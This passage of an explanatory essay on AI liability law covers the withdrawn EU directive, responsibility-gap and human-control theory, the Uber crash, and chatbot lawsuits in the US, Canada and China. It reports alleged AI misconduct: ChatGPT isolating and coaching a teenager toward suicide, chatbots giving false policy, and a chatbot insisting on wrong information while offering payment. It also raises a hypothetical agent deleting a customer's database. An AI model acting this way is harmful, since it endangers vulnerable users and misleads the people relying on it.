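| The breach influenced the AI system's output | The court would have presumed this if it was reasonably likely |
| The output caused the damage | The victim |

In the hospital example, the patient would have proved that the nurse entered the wrong weight and that the recommended dose caused the injury. The court could then have presumed that the wrong weight led to the wrong dose. The hospital could have rebutted that presumption by running the tool again with the correct weight and getting the same dose.

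For providers of high-risk systems, only certain breaches of the AI Act would have triggered the presumption, including poor training data, inadequate accuracy and a design that didn't allow effective human oversight. A deployer could have triggered it by failing to monitor the system as the instructions required, or by not suspending it when appropriate. The presumption would also have applied to other AI systems, but only where the court found it excessively difficult to prove the causal link.

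The presumption fits oversight failures rather badly because the text required the breach to have influenced the system's output. Wrong data changes the output, but a missing override button usually just makes a bad output harder to stop. A court might still have read the provision generously.

Recital 15 created a bigger problem by leaving out cases where the system only gave information or advice and a person then caused the harm by acting on it. The Commission reasoned that such harm could be traced to a human act, so causation would be no harder to prove than usual. But the Italian and German professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a biased AI as often as a fair one. A manager may believe she made her own decision, and a claimant would struggle to prove how much the AI's score influenced it.

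Wilson and colleagues point out that the exclusion gave companies an incentive to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did. The hospital might also have relied on the exclusion, since a doctor or nurse usually gives the drug. The proposal could therefore have denied victims help because of weak oversight, even though they would need help most when the overseer had little influence.

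### Why the Commission withdrew it

The proposal was a compromise. Consumer organisations and academic institutions had strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses that responded to the consultation considered strict liability disproportionate. The European Commission chose the milder measures and promised to reconsider strict liability five years after the deadline for countries to adopt them.

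Neither side was fully satisfied with the proposed EU AI liability rules. According to Wilson and colleagues, citizen groups complained that the proposal protected commercial secrets better than it protected claimants, who still faced the huge obstacle of proving causation. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, worried about overlap with the new product liability rules but saw enough gaps in them to continue work on the proposal. In July 2024 the Commission circulated a version aligned with the final AI Act, which gave deployers more responsibility.

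In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). The announcement followed a speech in Paris by the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticising European AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have contributed but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, objected to the withdrawal, according to Euronews (2025).

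The Commission approved the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive on 16 July 2025 and published the notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

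In 2022 the Commission had argued almost the opposite, warning that without a directive, companies would face 27 different liability regimes. Virkkunen had a point, because the proposal didn't harmonise the meaning of fault and let countries keep rules that were more favourable to victims. But withdrawing it leaves all those differences in place and drops the proposed common rules on evidence. The lack of agreement between governments seems a better explanation for the withdrawal than fragmentation.

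### Claims that now depend on national law

Fault-based claims remain available, but their strength varies from country to country. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, writes that in Malta, proving an AI malfunction and deciding who is responsible for it would require a complex analysis of each case. National law now largely decides claims such as these:

- A patient sues a hospital because its staff used a sound dosing tool carelessly.
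- A rejected applicant claims for lost earnings.
- A company claims for its own losses after another company's AI agent deletes its records.
- A welfare recipient sues a public agency over a wrongly stopped payment.

EU law still helps with some of them. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by breaches of data protection law, and EU equality law makes discrimination easier to prove. An applicant who can show that the tool marked down people with foreign accents is therefore in a better position than one it marked down because of a poor microphone.

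### Matthias's responsibility gap

Better access to evidence wouldn't help if nobody was at fault. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines will make such cases more common. The argument has five steps:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
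2. The manual for an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Human supervision can't always restore control. The machine may have better information than its supervisor or act too quickly for her, and supervision may cost too much.
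5. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough control to be held responsible fairly.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, and concludes that we must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap in morality and law.

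Overseers often miss errors, which supports the fourth step. The inference from the third step to the fifth is weaker. A lift manufacturer can't predict which executive will be stranded, but it can predict that somebody will be, and it could program the lift to answer every call within five minutes. Matthias replies that a statistical fact about lifts is no guarantee against errors. But negligence law usually requires only that the company take reasonable care over risks it could foresee.

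Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the argument, but one can exist without the other. Under strict product liability, the maker of an insulin app that learns a dangerous dose can owe compensation even if nobody deserves blame. When the victim has to prove fault, as the job applicant does, she can go without compensation if nobody is to blame.

### Meaningful human control

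Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, treat the gap as something designers can prevent. They take the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted people to stay in charge but nobody had explained exactly what that meant. They argue that having a person present isn't enough, for example if her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on, and they propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

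**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A hiring tool that scores applicants by the quality of their microphones fails in the same way, because the retailer's reason for using it was to find good shop assistants.

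**Tracing** requires at least one person, somewhere in the system's design or use, who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but we blame him because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

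This answers Matthias by locating control in an earlier decision. Perhaps nobody could have prevented the lift's error on the day, but somebody decided to install a learning lift and should have understood what it might do. The person in control doesn't have to be the operator or be nearby.

The tracking and tracing conditions can be hard to apply. People may disagree about whose reasons a system should track, since a retailer may want fast hiring while applicants want a fair hearing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this happens and that a system under meaningful human control can still serve a bad purpose. A company might satisfy the tracing condition by finding one engineer who understands the tool, even if she has no say in whether the company sells it. Their theory also doesn't settle who should pay for any harm.

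Others doubt that a new theory of control is needed, because existing practices already assign responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version of this view by Roorda, who argues that NATO's procedures for choosing targets are enough to keep autonomous weapons under control. Roorda's reasoning is that commanders who follow the procedures will use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and a commander who ignores them is clearly to blame for what happens.

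The civilian equivalent would be to rely on the duties of providers, deployers and employers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that such rules help determine who is in control, but object to the assumption that today's rules will be enough for any future system. There is some evidence that companies haven't settled this internally either. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals at companies that use AI, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility.

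The view that existing practices are enough seems mostly right about compensation, at least where strict liability applies. It is less convincing about blame, because an organisation can assign responsibility to someone without giving her any real control.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which people wrongly blame the nearest human operator for a failure she had limited control over. In this "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

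One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and the instrument the operators relied on misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

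Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes. Automation had left the pilots with less practice at flying by hand, and they had to take over suddenly in an emergency. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion.

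Elish doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong, or that every automated system creates a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display suggested to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer got the blame, and investigators had months to find the software error before the story became widely known. Elish thinks crumple zones are more likely right after a dramatic accident, when reporters need an explanation and the operator's actions are the easiest part to understand.

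Elish writes about public perceptions in the United States rather than legal liability, and a few selected accidents can't show how common the pattern is. But the theory can be tested, because it predicts that when a person and an automated system fail together, the person will receive more blame than their control over the outcome justifies.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to The Parliament Magazine, it had been in autonomous mode for just under 20 minutes and alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before the collision.

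Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver could be charged. Elish recounts that the preliminary federal report, two months later, also described failures in the software. The software had misidentified Herzberg, and Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever it was driving the car.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, published its final report in November 2019. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

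The board also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

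The case only partly fits Elish's theory. The driver had a brake pedal, a clear instruction to watch the road and several seconds in which to act, so she had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Some blame seems fair. But Uber also chose to give one person alone a monotonous job that people are known to do badly, and to run the car without its automatic braking. The company paid compensation, but only the driver received a criminal sentence. This outcome is quite close to what Elish predicted in 2019, before the driver was charged.

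### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Experiments can isolate what affects blame by changing one detail and keeping everything else the same. A team led from Brown University gave more than 1,300 people descriptions of a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants saw the radiologist as more culpable when an AI system had found the abnormality.

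Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up that tested whether the order of work matters. In it, 282 mock jurors read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in her duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

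The second reading didn't change the diagnosis or the injury, so jurors seem to have rewarded visible effort. That isn't unreasonable, since an independent first reading can also help reduce automation bias. But reading twice takes more time, and a hospital might adopt the practice mainly to look better in court.

In the earlier research, jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when she had agreed with the AI than when she had disagreed with it. They were also more lenient when they learned how often the AI made errors. The first result doesn't fit the idea of a moral crumple zone very well, because jurors seem to blame a radiologist less for missing a bleed when the AI missed it too.

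The findings suggest that a radiologist who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong can expect harsher treatment than one who makes the same mistake by agreeing with it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing, and that patients then bear the cost of unnecessary follow-up tests. This pressure to agree could also make doctors worse at catching the AI's errors, which is the main reason for having them check it.

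These cases were hypothetical, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, though lawyers negotiate partly by guessing what a jury would do. Participants in the 2026 study judged only whether the radiologist had met her duty, so the results can't show how jurors would have divided blame between her, the hospital and the company that made the AI.

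### When blaming an overseer is fair

An overseer deserves blame for missing an error only if she had real authority to act, adequate information and enough time, and failed to use them with reasonable care. These conditions are close to those Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The similarity makes sense, because it is unfair to blame someone for failing to oversee a system she couldn't have overseen effectively.

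| Overseer | Authority | Information | Time | Is blame fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 technician | Could stop the treatment | The display was misleading | Irrelevant without a warning | No |
| Three Mile Island operators | Limited | The instruments were misleading | Little at first, with many alarms | Mostly not |
| Hiring manager who sees only a score | Could reject the score | Almost none | 18 seconds | No |
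| Hiring manager with the recording and a warning about poor audio | Could reject the score | Good | 10 minutes | Yes, if she ignored the warning |
| Tempe safety driver | Could brake or steer | Could see the road, but had almost no warning from the car | A few seconds, if she was watching | Partly |

When an overseer wasn't able to act at the crucial moment, tracing helps assign responsibility by looking at why she couldn't. If she was watching a film, she gave up that ability herself. If she was in the tenth hour of a shift her employer had scheduled, the responsibility goes back mostly to the employer. An overseer who knows she can't do the job properly may still have a duty to report it, but it would be harsh to expect this of a worker who risks dismissal for complaining.

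Courts should also judge an overseer by what trained people can actually do, not by the standard of someone who never loses concentration. If the retailer plants errors in a test and finds that its managers catch only 30% of them, a manager who misses a similar error in real work probably hasn't been careless, but the retailer probably has been if it saw this result and changed nothing.

A court can also divide blame, finding both that an overseer was careless and that the company gave her a badly designed job. In 2025, a Florida jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla. Sharing blame is harder in criminal law, because a prosecutor decides separately whether to charge each party, and it is much easier to prosecute a distracted driver than to prosecute a company for putting one person in the car instead of two.

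## Liability law outside the EU

EU legislation classifies commercial software as a product. Many other legal systems are still applying older laws to AI case by case. They differ most on whether AI is a product, whether a company can avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and whether the supplier or the user is liable for a wrong output.

| Place | Is AI software a product? | Does the AI's autonomy excuse the company? | Who answers for a wrong output? |
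|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unsettled, though a federal judge let product claims against a chatbot app go ahead | Not in California, where a statute bars the argument | It depends on the claim |
| England and Wales | Usually only inside a physical product | No, because AI can't itself be liable | Usually whoever was careless |
| British Columbia, Canada | Not decided in the leading case | No, according to a small-claims tribunal | The company that put the chatbot on its website |
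| China | A Hangzhou court treated a chatbot as a service | AI isn't a legal person, but its promises don't automatically bind the company | The supplier, if it was careless |

### Three kinds of American claim

American product liability is mostly state law. If the company with the insulin app sells it in California and a customer injects too much after a long run, she could bring three kinds of claim.

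In many US states, a user who brings a design-defect claim over an app must show that a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer. In California, the user can instead show either that the app was less safe than an ordinary user would expect or that its design caused the injury. If the user shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

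For example, if a cap on doses after exercise would cost $200,000 a year and prevent 40 hospital stays costing a total of $600,000 ($15,000 each), a jury would probably find the app defective without it. If the cap would prevent only five stays, the company would have a better argument, although juries also consider pain and the risk of death.

A failure-to-warn claim concerns risks that the company knew about or could have discovered. The customer also has to show that a proper warning would have changed what happened. Evidence that users ignore warnings helps her argue that the company should have built in a cap, but it also suggests that she would have ignored a better warning.

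A negligence claim is about the company's behaviour, such as whether it tested the app on people who exercise, and doesn't require the app to be a product. If a court decides that an AI system is a service, the strict liability claims fail but the negligence claim may survive.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had used it heavily, died by suicide in 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The company asked the court to dismiss the case. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that product liability law doesn't apply to a service or to intangible content and ideas, and that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as it protects films and video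 games.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that she rejected the company's free speech argument. She put it a little more cautiously, saying she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

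The distinction between design and ideas works well for age checks but less well for a chatbot's personality. Training a chatbot to sound affectionate and keep people talking is a design choice, but users experience it only through its words. A court could therefore describe the same harmful conversation as a defective feature or as protected expression.

Conway didn't decide that the app was defective or that it caused the death. A defendant who files a motion to dismiss argues that the claim would fail even if everything in the complaint were true, which Bussing calls a legal "So what?" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. If the judge refuses the motion, the claimant still has to prove her case.

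In January 2026 Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), they had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the settlement covered all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. No jury heard the evidence, and Conway's ruling doesn't bind other judges.

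### The cases against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They say that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family and coached him towards his death. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims could succeed even if the court decided that ChatGPT was not a product.

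OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it. A jury could take those messages as evidence that a safeguard worked, or that the system repeatedly detected a serious danger and let the conversation continue.

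At the end of January 2026, a judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among them. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, written by lawyers for the claimants, says one San Francisco court will handle the shared pretrial issues. Coordination avoids repeated work but isn't a finding that ChatGPT is defective. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families were still waiting for an answer at the start of December 2026.

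A related federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and himself. The judge allowed the suit against OpenAI to continue alongside a similar one in state court, but did not rule on whether the company was liable (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths*, 2026).

Victims and families have sued OpenAI in Florida over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. There too, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their suits, and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). These claims look harder to win than Raine's because the injuries came from another person's deliberate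 crime.

### Britain's proposal to treat software as a product

In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, which it defines as goods or electricity. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, concluded that this definition typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product (summarised in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*). An insulin pump with faulty dosing software is therefore covered, but an app that gives the same wrong dose probably isn't.

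On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, proposed to remove it. The Commission's *Product liability* project page lists software and AI systems as products, however the customer receives them, and also includes design features of social media and other online platforms. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law To Cover Harms* (2026) notes that the consultation asks whether AI models should count as well as complete AI systems. Including models would matter to a developer that supplies a model to the app company but never deals with patients.

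Much of the plan follows the EU directive, including its approach to missing updates, substantial modifications and time limits.

The most original proposal is the "risk-sharing mechanism" that Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) describes for claimants who have an arguable case but face exceptional difficulty in getting evidence. The company could accept or dispute the alleged defect, and would pay 50% of the damages if it accepted. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, a court could adjust the 50%, and a company that disputed the defect would have to rebut a presumption that it existed.

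Suppose the injured app user's damages are £20,000 and everyone agrees that the dose caused her injury. Accepting the defect would cost the company £10,000. Disputing it would cost nothing if the company rebutted the presumption and £20,000 if it failed. Leaving legal fees aside, the company should dispute the defect only if its chance of success is above 50%. If disputing it also meant paying £4,000 in unrecoverable expert fees, the chance would have to be above 70%.

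The claimant would avoid a long argument about how the model works, and could recover half her damages when she might otherwise get nothing. But the discount is most attractive to a company that knows its app is defective, because it has the least chance of rebutting the presumption. Courts would need to use their power to adjust the 50% and also issue strong disclosure orders. Otherwise, companies could benefit from keeping poor records.

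The Law Commission's plan is less generous to claimants than the directive in some other respects. The Law Commission doesn't propose a presumption of causation, although it asks for views on one. Its plan would also leave out the connected digital services that the directive includes, because claimants can sue the producer directly. But the plan would make more online marketplaces liable and let some close relatives claim for their own psychiatric harm, including parents of a child harmed by a chatbot.

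None of this is law yet. People can comment until 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government will then decide whether to legislate. But the new EU directive applies in Northern Ireland, so a patient in Belfast may soon be able to bring a strict liability claim over an app when a patient in Liverpool could not.

### Blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's database, neither the company nor the agent's developer can defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone.

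The statute doesn't make either of them automatically liable. The customer still has to prove the elements of an ordinary claim. Defendants can argue that their AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. AB 316 would allow OpenAI's main defence in Raine, that ChatGPT didn't cause the death.

Defendants may be able to recover part of the autonomy defence by arguing about foreseeability. AB 316 bars them from arguing that the agent decided to act by itself, but they can still argue that no reasonable engineer could have predicted what it did, and lawyers will surely make that argument instead. The law therefore leaves Matthias's responsibility gap partly open for claims that depend on fault, but it stops a company from using its own decision to give an agent wide powers as an excuse.

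A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a stronger version of the defence. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said customers could buy a ticket and then claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure a statement was accurate and the customer had reasonably relied on it.

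Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have checked the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. This is a sensible limit on how much users should have to oversee an AI, since the airline could check its own fare rules much more easily. The award was about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal's ruling was a final decision on the facts, unlike the one in Garcia, but small-claims tribunals don't set binding precedent.

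English law reaches a similar position on legal personality. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reasons that AI can't be liable itself, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains that an employer can be liable when an employee uses AI carelessly, because the employee did something wrong. If nobody was careless, the employer isn't liable on this basis. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that English courts can adapt existing rules step by step. That is probably true, but it gives little help to someone who has to decide now whether to sue.

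### A chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

A Chinese case shows why rejecting AI personhood doesn't always help the user. In 2025 a man asked a chatbot about a university, and it gave him wrong information about the campus. When he corrected it, the chatbot generated replies insisting that the information was right and offering to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

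The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim in a ruling that became widely known in January 2026. It held that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't make a binding promise, and that the chatbot's offer didn't express the company's intention either. The court also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault. He lost because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable technical steps to reduce them, and because he hadn't proved an actual loss. Neither side appealed, so the judgment became final.

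Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake and the Chinese developer didn't, but the facts of the two cases help explain the different outcomes. Air Canada's chatbot answered a question about the airline's own fares, and Moffatt spent money because of the answer. The Hangzhou chatbot was a general assistant that made a strange offer of compensation, which few people would take for company policy. A bank whose chatbot quotes its own mortgage rates should expect to be treated more like Air Canada, even in a country that requires proof of fault.

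The Hangzhou court's approach gives developers a reason to reduce errors, because their precautions affect whether they are liable. But users may struggle to show that those precautions were inadequate, for the same reasons that the rejected job applicant would struggle in Europe. Chinese courts don't generally treat one another's judgments as binding, so another Chinese court might rule differently if a medical chatbot's mistake injured someone.

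### When the supplier acts for the employer

In the United States, a rejected job applicant may be able to sue a hiring tool's supplier for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Federal employment discrimination laws mostly cover employers, but they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was such an agent, but dismissed his separate theory that it was an employment agency (Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024)). She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to Workday, whose software recommended some candidates and rejected others. By contrast, she said, a company that makes spreadsheet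 software wouldn't be the agent of an employer who used it to filter out older applicants.

Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed at this stage, but his disparate impact claims went ahead. Disparate impact claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally. They suit AI well because a model has no intentions to prove. The surviving claims cover race, sex, age and disability, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*.

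Control is the difficult part of treating Workday as an employer's agent. An agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but an employer can't see how Workday's model ranks people. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that agency law requires only a right of control, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, change the settings, audit the results and override individual decisions. This seems persuasive as a reading of agency law, though it means that the power to override decisions would help to make the supplier liable even if no employer used it.

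The hardest cases involve tools that only make recommendations. Chang argues that the supplier is an agent if recruiters almost always follow the tool, and probably isn't if they treat it as one input among several. Override rates would be important evidence under that test, but they could mislead a court. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often overruled the AI and still passed on its discrimination. Chang partly addresses this problem by arguing that a biased recommendation that drives a decision can support a claim even after a person approves it.

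In *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, the user kept control of the decision. ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about a radio host, which the journalist recognised as false within about an hour and a half. The host sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court granted the company summary judgment, ending the case there without a trial. According to Chang, the journalist chose the question and judged the answer, whereas Workday's customers handed over the screening itself.

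Workday also invoked *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to government agencies' readings of unclear laws. The company argued that a precedent allowing job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination had relied on such deference, but the district court disagreed. Chang argues that the agent theory is even safer from this challenge because it depends on the ordinary legal meaning of a word in the statute. President Trump's 2025 order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority doesn't stop private plaintiffs like Mobley from suing.

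In May 2025 the court gave preliminary certification to a nationwide group claim against Workday for age discrimination. This lets the court notify people who might join, though Workday can later ask it to break up the group. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 the court extended the claim to cover features from HiredScore, an AI recruitment company that Workday had bought.

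No court has yet decided that Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated, though lawyers have sometimes read too much into the later rulings. According to Bussing, not much happened in the March 2026 order. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary reports that in June the court let further claims proceed, including a theory that the software uses signs, such as employment gaps, that may correlate with disability.

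California has gone further by regulation. Since October 2025, its employment rules have defined an agent to include anyone who performs a function traditionally exercised by the employer, even through an automated system. This makes a claim against the supplier of a hiring tool considerably easier. The agreement between Lin's ruling, these regulations and Mobley's latest complaint is evidence that the theory is sound, but somewhat weaker evidence than Chang suggests, because the regulators finished their text after the ruling and Mobley benefits if the theory is accepted.

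Other applicants have avoided the agency question by suing under consumer reporting laws. A January 2026 lawsuit against Eightfold, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters, relies partly on the federal law that covers credit reports. In Britain, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks.

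### South Korea's oversight duties

South Korea's legislation is clearer on oversight than on compensation. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers "high-impact" AI, including systems for hiring and loan decisions. Businesses that develop such AI or offer products and services based on it must manage its risks, arrange human supervision, explain its results as far as technically possible and keep records of their safety measures.

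The Act resembles the EU's in these respects, but its maximum administrative fine is only 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A retailer that only uses a hiring tool may count as a user rather than an AI business, which would leave the main duties with the supplier. A rejected applicant would also have to seek compensation under other Korean laws, though a supplier's failure to arrange supervision might help her prove that the supplier was careless.

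### The AI LEAD Act and the fight over state law

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would settle the US debate over whether AI systems are products by classifying them as products nationwide. It would let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it would cover some losses that the EU directive leaves out.

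The bill puts most of the responsibility on developers. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, much as EU law treats a company that modifies a product as its manufacturer. Developers couldn't use contracts to waive users' rights. States could keep stronger protections.

Congress hasn't passed the bill. If it doesn't before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

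Other federal politicians want to limit state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House released a framework in which it asked Congress to override state laws that place undue burdens on AI. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress has not enacted a general override, so AB 316 remains in force.

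The White House framework would leave room for general laws, such as those that protect children and consumers. A negligence claim like the one in Raine would probably survive an override because negligence law applies to every kind of company, while AB 316 looks more exposed because it is specifically about AI. State attorneys general are already relying on general law. On 14 October 2026, eight of them each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

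## Self-driving vehicles and liability assigned by statute

Road traffic law ties responsibility to control more directly than most other law on AI. British and German legislators have decided in advance who is responsible while a car drives itself and what changes when a person takes over. American states rely more on permits and juries.

### Driver assistance and self-driving

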